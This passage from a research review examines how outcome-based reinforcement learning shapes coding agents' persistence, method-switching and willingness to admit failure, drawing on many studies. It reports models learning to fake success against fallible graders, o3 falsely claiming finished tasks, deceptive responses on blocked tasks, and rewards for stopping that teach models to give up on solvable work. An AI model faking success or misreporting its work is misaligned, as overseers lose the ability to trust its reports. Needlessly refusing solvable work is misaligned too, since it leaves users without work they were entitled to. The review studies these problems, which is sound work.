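Some developers also filter out training tasks with obstacles that should make an agent stop. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes reducing about 60,000 candidate tasks to about 2,000 of moderate difficulty, and excluding tasks that depended on outside services that might limit or block the agent's requests. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. Such filtering is a sensible way to get a reliable reward, but it leaves the model with little practice at recognizing blocked or badly specified tasks.

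Other pools keep more of the tasks that models fail. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) randomly discarded 90% of the coding tasks that none of 16 attempts had solved and kept the other 10%. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes sampling tasks evenly across pass rates from 0% to 80%. One of the training sets in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) has 512 tasks, including 77 that a model never solved in eight attempts. Pu and colleagues kept the hardest tasks and used larger groups of attempts so that rare successes would appear.

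However, a task that a model has never solved may still be solvable. Every task in the *AgentOmnia* pool comes with a worked solution, so even those with a pass rate of 0% can be solved. Keeping such tasks may make the prior worse, because the model eventually learns that more effort can solve tasks that seemed hopeless. Keeping impossible tasks wouldn't help by itself either, because a plain outcome reward gives the model zero for stopping honestly, just as it does for any other failure. The developer would also have to reward stopping or penalize effort.

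These reports document the filtering, but its effect on persistence is inferred. None of them tests whether a model trained on a filtered pool overestimates how many tasks are solvable. Testing this would require training two copies of a model, one with impossible tasks and one without, under a reward that distinguishes stopping from failing.

### Credit for wasted steps

Even on solvable tasks, an outcome reward can strengthen useless retries. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the credit assignment problem of working out which actions in a sequence deserve the reward. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as *TRIAGE* (2026) explains, so it does not address this problem. If an agent repeats a blocked command nine times, then repairs the fault another way and passes the tests, the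 update strengthens the nine retries as well as the repair. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) raises the same concern and proposes a separate signal that accounts for repeated failures.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, object that this looks only at successful attempts. Bad actions also appear in failed attempts, often more frequently, and there the update weakens them. If a model takes an action with probability *q*, and the action adds *r* to the chance of failure, they calculate its expected advantage as

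*qr*(*q* − 1).

This is negative whenever *r* is above zero and *q* is below 1. An action that the model takes half the time and that adds 10 percentage points to the risk of failure gets −0.025, so training should discourage it on average.

The argument holds for harmful actions, but not for every wasted retry. If the agent has plenty of steps left and effort carries no penalty, a useless retry leaves the chance of failure unchanged. Then *r* and the expected advantage are both zero, so the reward doesn't discourage the retry.

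The correction also shrinks as a habit gets stronger, from 0.25*r* when the model takes the action half the time to 0.09*r* when it does so 90% of the time. When Liu and colleagues measured how consistently models repeated actions, they found no decline during training. They attribute this to what they call gradient coupling, in which strengthening a good action can also strengthen a similar bad one because successive steps in an agent's task look so alike.

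Some implementations average updates over the length of each attempt before averaging over attempts. Pu and colleagues criticize this for giving too little weight to long attempts in which the agent recovers from errors. It also reduces the penalty per action in long failures, so each action in a failed attempt of 200 actions gets only a tenth of the penalty it would get in a failed attempt of 20. Pu and colleagues instead weight every token equally.

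### Graders that accept false success

The inequality changes again if the grader sometimes accepts work that isn't finished. Let *f* be the chance that it accepts a false claim of success. The chance of earning the reward rises from *p* to

*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

With *p* at 0.03 and *f* at 0.1, the expected reward for continuing is about 0.127. Stopping for a reward of 0.1 was the better choice with a perfect grader, but now the agent earns more by producing something that looks finished.

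A faulty grader also lets the model learn from impossible tasks, which would otherwise provide no training signal. If the grader wrongly passes one attempt in eight, that attempt has an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven have −0.125 each. The model then learns to fake success on tasks where it should have stopped.

OpenAI's *gpt 5*, the system card for the GPT-5 models, similarly warns that models may learn to cheat or trick fallible graders because doing so successfully earns a high reward. OpenAI's earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it hadn't, although this alone doesn't show which part of its training was responsible. Developers can repair or remove the tasks that models exploit, and *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions removing tasks after new exploits appeared during training.

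### What pushes toward stopping

Training setups usually include some pressure against persistence, most often a limit on steps. Under a limit, a useless retry can use up a step that a better method needed, so the agent is encouraged to change method. The limit does much less to encourage giving up, because an agent scores zero whether it runs out of steps or stops at once and reports the problem.

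A length penalty makes *k* positive. At 0.001 per step, fifty more steps reduce the reward by 0.05, which is enough to make stopping the better choice when *p* is 0.03. The penalty also makes a group of failed attempts informative, because short failures now score higher than long ones. But developers who filter out unsolved tasks remove most of these groups. A heavy penalty also discourages long attempts that would have succeeded.

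Discounting reduces the value of later rewards through a discount factor, γ, which Srivastava and Aggarwal describe as the balance between immediate and future rewards. If an agent has probability *p* of earning a reward of 1 after *T* more steps, continuing is worth *p*γᵀ. With γ at 0.99 and *T* at 100, a 3% chance of success is worth about 0.011. This is still above zero, so discounting can't make an agent prefer to stop unless stopping earns a reward.

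Outcome rewards don't necessarily make attempts longer overall. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that the median attempt on 113 software tasks fell from 150 steps before reinforcement learning to 98 afterwards. This drop doesn't show how long the agent would continue on an impossible task, because the medians include both passed and failed tasks, and a better agent finishes solvable tasks sooner.

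The most direct remedy is to raise *s*. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Knowing When to Quit*, tested this on arithmetic puzzles in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, this makes *s* 0.5, so refusing has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of a correct answer is below one half.

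The measure is the share of unsolved puzzles on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 65.5% before training and 99% after training with this reward. Raising *s* to the equivalent of 0.75 left it at 98%. For the larger Qwen3-14B, by contrast, the share fell from 78.6% to 23%. Training without any credit for refusals had raised the share in both models.

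Guan and colleagues think that the smaller model refused too rarely for the credit to have an effect. They therefore copied each failed attempt, replaced its ending with an admission that the model could not solve the puzzle, and added the copy to the training group. The share of wrong answers on unsolved puzzles fell to 7% in the smaller model and 1% in the larger one, and both models solved slightly more puzzles than before training. Admitting failure carried over only partly to Sudoku, which the models had not been trained on. There, the smaller model still gave wrong answers on 43% of unsolved puzzles and the larger one on 36%.

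Their explanation may be incomplete. They describe the untrained models as never refusing, but in their main results they report that Qwen3-8B refused 14% of the time before training. At that rate, about nine in ten groups of 16 attempts would contain a refusal if refusals were spread evenly. The refusals may instead have clustered on a few puzzles. Either way, the experiment shows that a favorable inequality is not enough, because the algorithm can strengthen stopping only when some attempts in training stop.

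OpenAI did something similar for agents. It gave gpt-5-thinking coding tasks without network or hardware access, tools that returned errors, and requests with missing information, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. On coding tasks with similar obstacles, 17% of its responses were deceptive, compared with 47% of o3's. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 11% for gpt-5-thinking and 61% for o3.

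The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of this reward. It also measures honesty rather than when an agent stops, so an agent could make thirty useless edits, truthfully report that they had failed, and get a perfect score.

### When to repair, replan or abandon

The inequality compares only continuing and stopping, but an agent can also continue by another method. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) develops a mathematical theory of when each response is best. Tewari checked the results numerically and compared the theory loosely with published planning experiments, but ran no agents and fitted no parameters to data.

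Let *d* be the share of the remaining plan that a disruption damages, including every step that depends on a broken one. The three payoffs are:

- Repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*ᴿ(*d*) − σδᴿ(*d*)*n*
- Replan: *V* − *c*ᴾ − σδᴾ*n*
- Abandon: *W*

*V* is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ is how much worse a patched plan is. The two *c* terms are the resources used by repairing and replanning. The plan has *n* remaining actions, δ is how much of the plan each response changes, and σ is the harm each change does to the people or other agents who rely on the plan. *W* is the value of the best alternative to the task, such as handing it to a person, and has the same role as *s*.

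Repair is worth less as the damage grows, while the values of replanning and abandoning the task stay the same. The best policy is therefore to repair up to some threshold of damage, and beyond it to choose whichever of the other two is worth more.

With Tewari's illustrative figures, *V* is 40 and *W* is 30. If σ is 0.25, replanning is worth 31. Repair is worth about 33.6 when half the plan is damaged and 26.2 when 90% is, so the agent should repair in the first case and replan in the second. If σ rises to 0.5, replanning is worth only 25, so the agent should still repair a half-damaged plan but abandon the task when 90% of the plan is damaged. If *W* were zero, as it is when stopping earns no reward, the agent would not abandon the task in any of these cases.

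Language models can write a new plan with little effort. The theory also implies that as the effort of replanning approaches zero, the best policy is to replan after every disruption, provided no one else relies on the old plan. If *W* is zero, an agent following this policy changes its method readily but doesn't give up the task.

When disruptions recur and every revision carries a penalty, the best policy is sometimes to keep following a plan that the agent would not choose if it were starting again. This looks like escalation of commitment, but the agent keeps the plan to avoid the future penalty for changing it. Past repairs do matter in this version, but unlike sunk costs, they count against keeping the plan. Each repair adds to what Tewari calls patch debt, an ongoing penalty for working with a much-altered plan, which can grow large enough to justify discarding the plan.

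Tewari also shows that measuring the damage first is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision and the expected gain outweighs the effort of measuring. In the backup case, one command would show who owns the configuration file. The agent could then decide whether to attempt another edit or report that it needs permission, so checking is worthwhile after the first refusal.

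## Whether outcome training makes models slower to change method

Rewarding only finished work makes an agent less likely to give up, but its effect on how readily the agent changes method is less clear. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues describe two plausible outcomes. A model might become more likely to stick with the familiar method, because that method earns most of the rewards in training. Or it might respond faster to failure, because switching at the right moment also earns rewards. To find out which happens, they needed a setting where they knew how strong a model's habit was and when switching became the better choice.

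### The key and the hammer

They trained small language models from scratch on records of the locked-chest game, the puzzle they also gave to OLMo-3-7B. With a normal lock, the key works on 80% of tries and the hammer does nothing. With a changed lock, the key never works and the hammer always works. Every failure produces the same message, so a player can't tell from the message whether the key failed by chance or because the lock changed.

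If a share ν of locks have changed, the probability that this is one of them after *k* failures with the key is

π = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ).

When only one try remains, the hammer succeeds with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice when π is above 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. If 5% of locks have changed, the best player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

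| Failures with the key | Chance that the lock has changed | Key works next time | Hammer works next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 87% |

The training text consisted of 9 million games played by a script. The script calculated π correctly and switched tools with probability π, rather than always choosing the better tool, so after two failures it picked the hammer 57% of the time. The models copied this behavior closely. They gave the hammer 22% of the two tools' combined probability after one failure and 56% after two.

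### More decisive in both directions

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task. The models received a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit and 0 otherwise. After this training, they chose the hammer less often after one failure (10% of the time, down from 22%) and more often after two (77%, up from 56%). When 30% of locks have changed, the hammer is already the better choice after one failure, and in that case the models went from choosing it 67% of the time to 84%.

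After training, the models were more decisive but not more stubborn. They were more likely to keep trying the key when that was the better choice and more likely to abandon it otherwise. On new puzzles, training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible player.

The key wins most games, but training favors the hammer after two failures, because attempts that switch to the hammer at that point win 57% of the time and those that try the key again win 35%.

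This result depends on a tight step limit. Training allowed between four and seven moves, so a wasted try could lose the game. Under the original limit of 20 moves, nearly every attempt would have succeeded eventually, and the models would have learned nothing from comparing attempts within a group. A coding agent with hundreds of steps left is closer to the 20-move game, so training may do little to make it drop a failing method early.

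### When the text rarely shows the switch

In the games described so far, the script often used the hammer at the right time. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made timely switches rarer by mixing in games from another script, which switches only after the key has failed four times. That script persists too long, and models trained on its games learn to do the same. Depending on the mixture, the hammer followed a second failure in as many as 1 in 23 decisions or as few as 1 in 23,000.

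At the most frequent level, 21 of 30 training runs learned to switch. At 1 in 232 or below, none of 90 runs did, and training cut the small probability that the models gave to the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The hammer was the better choice after two failures, but the models tried it so rarely that it almost never earned them a reward, while the key kept earning rewards in most games.

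The results were also close to all or nothing. The game has nine test pairings of obstacle and tool, including the chest and key. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools for none of them. It learned to switch for all nine in 53 runs, and for only some in the other 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the pairings, yet its probability of switching to that tool rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general rule to try the other tool after the usual one fails. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suspect that all the pairings depend on a shared mechanism inside the model, but they haven't looked for it.

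### Counting successful groups

Runs with the same settings could end at opposite extremes. The best predictor of whether the model would learn in a given run was the number of groups in which at least one attempt switched in time and won. The model can't learn to use the hammer from a group with no such attempt, and a second such attempt in the same group adds little.

The expected number of successful groups can be calculated before training. Let *q*ᵢ be the original model's chance of switching in time and winning on the puzzle given to group *i*. With *N* attempts per group, the expected number is

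*D* = Σᵢ (1 − (1 − *q*ᵢ)ᴺ).

The share of runs that learned to switch was about one in ten when *D* was 10, half when *D* was 35, and nine in ten when *D* was 80.

The formula explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. Suppose a run has 102,400 attempts, 5% of its puzzles have changed locks, and an attempt at one of those has a 2% chance of winning with the hammer. Groups of four give 25,600 groups, of which 1,280 face a changed lock, and about 99 of those should contain a winner. Groups of 256 give 400 groups, of which 20 face a changed lock. Nearly all 20 will contain a winner, but 20 is usually too few for the model to learn to switch. In the experiment, the model learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with groups of four, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

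Whether an action is too rare to learn also depends on the amount of training. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, no run learned it with the original amount of training. With four or eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs did, almost exactly the 15.1 that the formula predicted. An action ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original training for an even chance of being learned. Training longer worked better than starting over. One long run succeeded in 9 of 10 cases, but when the researchers divided the same training into eight runs, each starting from the original model, at least one of the eight succeeded in only 3 of 10 cases.

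Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated the tests under twelve changes to the training recipe, including different learning rates and model sizes. The number of successful groups remained a better predictor than the number of winning attempts or distinct puzzles. But the threshold changed, and a lower learning rate required two to three times as many successful groups, so there is no reason to expect the threshold of 35 to hold for a commercial model.

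### How reward can strengthen a habit learned from text

In this experiment, over-persistence came from the text and grew during outcome-based reinforcement learning, even though the reward favored switching, because the model seldom tried the better action. Growth during reinforcement learning is therefore compatible with both the inheritance hypothesis and the training-pressure hypothesis, which complicates the comparison between training stages.

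To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know how often the better action appeared during training and what reward it received. Suppose the agent repairing the backup job could ask the file's owner to make the change. If its training environments never included an owner who could reply, asking was never rewarded, even if it would have been sensible. More training in the same environments wouldn't help, because the expected number of successful groups would still be zero.

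Switching in general is less likely to be rare for a model trained on ordinary text, because that text is full of people trying one fix after another. The final version of OLMo-3-7B switched methods readily after a single failure. A model seems more likely to inherit a reluctance to try particular alternatives, such as asking for help, than a reluctance to change method in general.

The experiment has other limits. The largest model had 85 million parameters, the game's language had only 108 words, and every run used some form of GRPO. Continuing had no connection to past investment, so the late-switching script shows over-persistence but not a sunk cost effect. The models also had no action for giving up, so the experiment tests only changing method.

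### Choosing between buttons

Experiments with larger models also find that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how the model behaved before training. Several use multi-armed bandits, games in which each button gives a random reward around its own hidden average. A player has to try enough buttons to find a good one and then keep pressing it.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Given ten buttons and 50 turns, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons and the larger two tried 65%. All three tended to settle early on the best button they had found.

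Schmied and colleagues also gave the models records in which one button had been pressed up to 100 times in a row. With many repetitions, the smallest model chose that button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, while the largest chose it 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this "frequency bias" comes from pretraining, which would make it another case of a model continuing the pattern in its context.

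Reinforcement learning weakened the bias. When the record contained up to ten repetitions, the share of choices that went to the repeated button fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high for longer records. With training, the share of buttons that the smallest model tried also rose by 12%, after an initial decrease. Rewarding the model for trying new buttons during training raised that share further, from 50% to 70%. However, the model received rewards after every turn, so it got much more direct feedback on a bad choice than an agent rewarded once, at the end of a task.

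The largest model also often failed to act on its own calculations. Asked to work out which button a standard algorithm would press, it identified the right one 87% of the time. But it chose the best button it had already tried more often than the one the algorithm recommended (58% versus 21%). An agent could similarly work out that it should abandon a failing method, but then try that method again.

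Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, found what looks like the opposite effect. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on five-button games and tested it on games of 300 turns. Training with ordinary rewards raised its average payoff from 0.79 to 1.01 and increased how often it pressed the best button from 63% to 80% of the time. But it also made the model more likely to abandon the best button for good. By turn 150, the untrained model had done so in no games, the trained model in 4.7%, and a version trained to match an expert algorithm's choices in 9.4%.

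These rates come from 64 games, so 4.7% is three games and 9.4% is six. The reasoning of the version trained on the expert's choices provides better evidence, because it shows how a good method could be lost. The expert algorithm adds a bonus to each button's average payoff:

*C* × √(log *t* / *n*),

where *C* is a constant, *t* is the number of turns so far and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The bonus for a neglected button grows as *t* increases, so the algorithm eventually tries it again. In one of its training settings, the model arrived at a formula with log(*n* + 1) in place of log *t*. A neglected button's bonus then never grows, and a button that was unlucky early may never get another chance.

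The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Before training, Gemma settled too early, while Qwen pressed the button with the best average so far only 49% of the time in the first 50 turns. Training led Gemma to try more buttons and Qwen to concentrate on fewer, which increased the reward both received. As in the hammer game, reinforcement learning changed behavior in whichever direction increased reward. But the trained Qwen sometimes dropped the best method too soon, even though its average reward was higher.

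### Recovering from an error

The most relevant result for agents comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). Zhu, Jin and colleagues compared the quality of Qwen3-4B's next action in the same situations before and after reinforcement learning. One task was FrozenLake, a grid game in which they could calculate the value of each move exactly. The other was a coding task, scored by the share of tests passed.

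| Measure | FrozenLake | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chose the better action, all situations | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model chose the better action, just after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success when continuing after an error, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success when continuing after an error, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Training did not improve the average action, and may have made it slightly worse, but it improved what the model did after a mistake. This is evidence against the idea that outcome rewards make agents persist with a failed action. However, recovering may mean correcting a detail of the same approach, so the result doesn't directly measure changing method. Zhu and colleagues also inserted the errors themselves, one wrong action at a time, so the model never faced a long record of its own failures.

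With a large turn budget, the trained models did much better than the untrained ones, but with a small budget the advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. That pattern would make sense if outcome-based reinforcement learning taught models to recover from mistakes instead of avoiding them. Zhu and colleagues propose varying the turn budget during training, and report that this improved performance across budgets. In the hammer game, too, wasted tries did harm because the limit was tight.

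### Reasoning models that override instructions

A different kind of test provides evidence that reasoning models are more stubborn. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed a condition in well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one puzzle, the rabbits from the Fibonacci problem are permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and produced the Fibonacci sequence anyway.

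Jang and colleagues counted only answers whose early reasoning showed that the model had understood the changed condition, to separate stubbornness from misunderstanding. The table shows the share of those answers that were correct on the 80 puzzles.

| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 66% | 52% |
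| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 69% |

The comparison by Jang and colleagues doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the drop, because Qwen3 is one model with two modes. The difference between its scores reflects the effect of reasoning at length, not of a training stage. They describe the rigidity as a limitation of reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, but leave open which part of that training is responsible. When they cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning early, its score on modified problems from a mathematics competition rose from 33% to 54%, but its score on the original problems fell from 75% to 31%, so the reasoning that misled it on the modified problems also helped it solve the originals.

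*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds that when a model makes a wrong assumption early in a long chain of thought, its later reasoning tends to justify the assumption. Deleting the text from that point and starting again helps because it removes the assumption from the context. Justifying the assumption resembles escalation of commitment, but the model could simply be continuing from what it has already written.

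Training can also teach a model to start over. *Re²* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that lets a model abandon a line of reasoning and restart the problem. On problems that the original model could never solve, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often gave a wrong answer with muddled reasoning. The model trained to restart couldn't solve them either, but it almost always tried again instead of giving a final answer.

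### Whether reinforcement learning only amplifies

The hammer experiment is relevant to a wider debate about whether reinforcement learning creates new behavior or makes existing behavior more common. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable, pass@1 should rise, but a model without that training should match its success rate when both are given enough attempts.

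*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported this pattern and concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were all present in the base models. Some newer results are consistent with this. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on reinforcement learning, first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points while success within 64 attempts fell by about three. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which changing the pretraining data changed which behaviors reinforcement learning later amplified.

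Studies of agents offer more evidence that training adds new abilities. *KARL* (2026) reports that after training, a search agent's best result in two attempts beat the original model's best in sixteen. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave models 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required one search to build on another. The trained model solved five questions that the original never solved, and failed one that the original did solve.

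That is weak evidence, because a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. On mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, the same model gained three and lost three. The original models in both studies had already been post-trained, so neither comparison shows what came from pretraining alone.

The disagreement may come partly from the choice of tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training tasks were at the edge of what the model could do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training mostly improved formatting, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408. Both results fit the successful-group count, in which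 a new behavior needs some early successes and enough training to accumulate them. Developers can also supply the first examples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that teacher guidance on problems near the model's limit, followed by reinforcement learning, improved both pass@1 and pass@256.

Whether a model changes method depends most on whether it knows another one. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned to solve puzzles by working forward, backward or both. Reinforcement learning then taught the models that knew both methods to choose the right one for each problem. Models that knew only one plateaued on harder problems, at about 60% accuracy for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning. Training might also leave a model with fewer alternatives when its usual method fails. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via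 Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that training collapsed a model's solutions to most training problems into two to four patterns.

The training-pressure hypothesis can still be right if reinforcement learning mostly amplifies behaviors the base model already has. A base model might learn from its pretraining text to continue pointlessly in 1% of attempts, and training that never rewards stopping could make that common.

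## What outcome training does to a model's readiness to give up

Questions that have no answer, such as a math problem with a necessary figure missing, are the simplest way to test whether rewards for finished work make a model less willing to admit failure. They show whether training changes how often a model reports that it can't succeed, but not how long an agent would keep trying, because the model replies only once.

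### Refusals before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition math problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, so the reward for stopping, *s*, was zero. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, so giving up was allowed throughout.

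All four models refused less often after training. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards, and the other three ended at 1% or less. The models did not refuse often before training, so the drop is large in relative terms but smaller in percentage points. The count includes only replies that gave those exact words as the final answer, so a model that explained what was missing and then gave no answer would not have counted as refusing.

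Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini had written these by, for example, deleting a condition or making it vague. Refusing an unanswerable problem earned a reward of 1, and refusing an ordinary one still earned 0.

| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems, ordinary training | Same, with 10% unanswerable problems | Accuracy on 2023 competition problems, ordinary training | Same, with 10% unanswerable problems |
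|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

Accuracy fell most on the competition problems, but there were only 40 of them. On most of the other math tests, it fell by five points or less. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but refused about 90% of the time when 30% were. That fits the earlier puzzle experiments by Guan and colleagues, in which a reward for refusing had little effect on a model that seldom refused.

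Refusals also spread to factual questions, which were not part of the training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary training. However, all the answerable questions in the study were about math, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%.

Some loss of accuracy is what this reward should produce. Let *u* be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, and *a* the chance that the model gets it right if it has an answer. Refusing earns *u* on average, and answering earns (1 − *u*)*a*, so refusing pays when

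*a* < *u* / (1 − *u*).

If a model can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, and 10% are unanswerable, it should refuse whenever its chance of solving an answerable one is below 11%. The threshold rises to 43% when 30% are unanswerable, and at 50% the model should refuse everything. The real models could partly tell the difference, so they did much better than this. Even so, raising the unanswerable share from zero to 50% reduced average accuracy from about 55% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% in Llama. A developer who adds too many impossible tasks would therefore teach a model to give up on hard problems it could have solved.

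### Which stage reduces abstention

Shi and colleagues compared models before and after one kind of training, while Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, followed a model through several stages. Their benchmark has more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. A model counts as abstaining if it asks for the weight or points out that it is missing, so it doesn't need to use a fixed phrase. Another language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time in a sample.

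Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1, has a released version from each stage of post-training. Instruction tuning and preference tuning made abstention more common on most types of question. Outcome-based reinforcement learning on math problems and checkable instructions then made it less common. Kirichenko and colleagues found consistent results in the 70-billion-parameter version.

This is close to the comparison between training stages needed to test the two hypotheses, and the change is in the direction the training-pressure hypothesis predicts. The exception was questions with missing context, like the one about the dog, where abstention had already dropped sharply during instruction tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the instruction data contained few such questions. So a model can learn to always answer by training on examples in which the assistant always answers,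 before it is rewarded for correct answers.

The benchmark's best-known result, an average drop of 24% in abstention, is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. It comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the instruction-tuned models on which their developers built them. Both reasoning models learned by imitating written reasoning, not from rewards for their own attempts. The drop may show that a model can learn from another model's reasoning to answer rather than abstain, but it doesn't measure the effect of outcome rewards.

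Reasoning for longer didn't help these models abstain. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave s1.1 a larger reasoning budget, its accuracy rose, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable math problems and less often on another. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. The models seem to fail mainly because they answer even when they recognize that a problem is impossible. A system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, which would be hard to explain if they couldn't recognize unanswerable questions at all.

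The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of these effects may be different in current ones.

### How much to pay for stopping

A reward for stopping can also be too high. In one experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, a small Qwen model earned *r* for a correct answer to a grade-school math problem, *b* for "I don't know", and nothing for a wrong answer. Every problem had an answer, and the model was right 70% of the time when it gave one. With success rate *p*, their rule predicts that training will keep the model answering when

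*pr* > *b*.

This is the earlier inequality for continuing, without a penalty for effort. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, a reward above about 0.7 for "I don't know" should teach this model to stop answering.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and finding bugs in code. In each, the model could choose a response that always earned a reward or attempt one that earned a reward only if a checker accepted it. The model had abandoned the attempts by the end of most runs in which *pr* started well below *b*, but none in which it started above *b*.

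Near the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model improved fast enough, because its success rate rose with practice but it practiced less as it switched to the safe response. To confirm this, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control in which attempts were rewarded at random, at the model's original success rate, so improving did not increase the reward. Below the threshold, every control run collapsed into the safe response, while some runs with a real checker recovered.

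Rewards for honest stopping need care because they can teach an agent to give up too early. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and an honest stop earns 0.4. An agent that succeeds at 30% of its tasks early in training would earn more on average by stopping than by trying. It may then give up on tasks it would have learned to do, even if more training would have raised its success rate to 80%.

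Bottman and Oblomkov propose rewarding attempts generously at first and reducing their relative payoff once the model has improved. They tried this on the harder logic puzzles, at a payoff slightly below the original model's threshold. In three runs, the model still chose the honest verdict on at least 67% of the puzzles where the safe response was wrong. Runs that used the final payoff from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and reached 47% at most with further training. For an agent, the equivalent would be raising the reward for stopping only after it had become competent. The evidence comes from small models giving single replies, so it is unclear how well this would work on tasks with hundreds of steps.

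It is also hard to check that a stop is justified. A test can confirm that a backup job works, but it usually can't confirm that nobody could have repaired it with the permissions available. If any claim of impossibility earns the reward, the agent can earn it by calling a task impossible when it could have finished it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward that reduces this problem for questions already labeled answerable or unanswerable. It penalizes refusing an answerable question. For an unanswerable one, it gives some credit for abstaining and a further 0.7 if a verifier confirms that the model has identified the missing information. In the backup case, a similar reward would give more credit for reporting which account has to change the file than for just saying that the repair failed.

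### Stopping too early and too late

A model that rarely admits failure doesn't necessarily work harder, and it may stop sooner if it can earn the reward by guessing. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which an agent gathers evidence and ends the task by answering. In one task, the agent looks for an object hidden under one of four cups. After it has lifted two cups without finding the object, lifting one more would show where it is. But a guess is right half the time, and an outcome reward gives a lucky guess the same score as an answer based on evidence.

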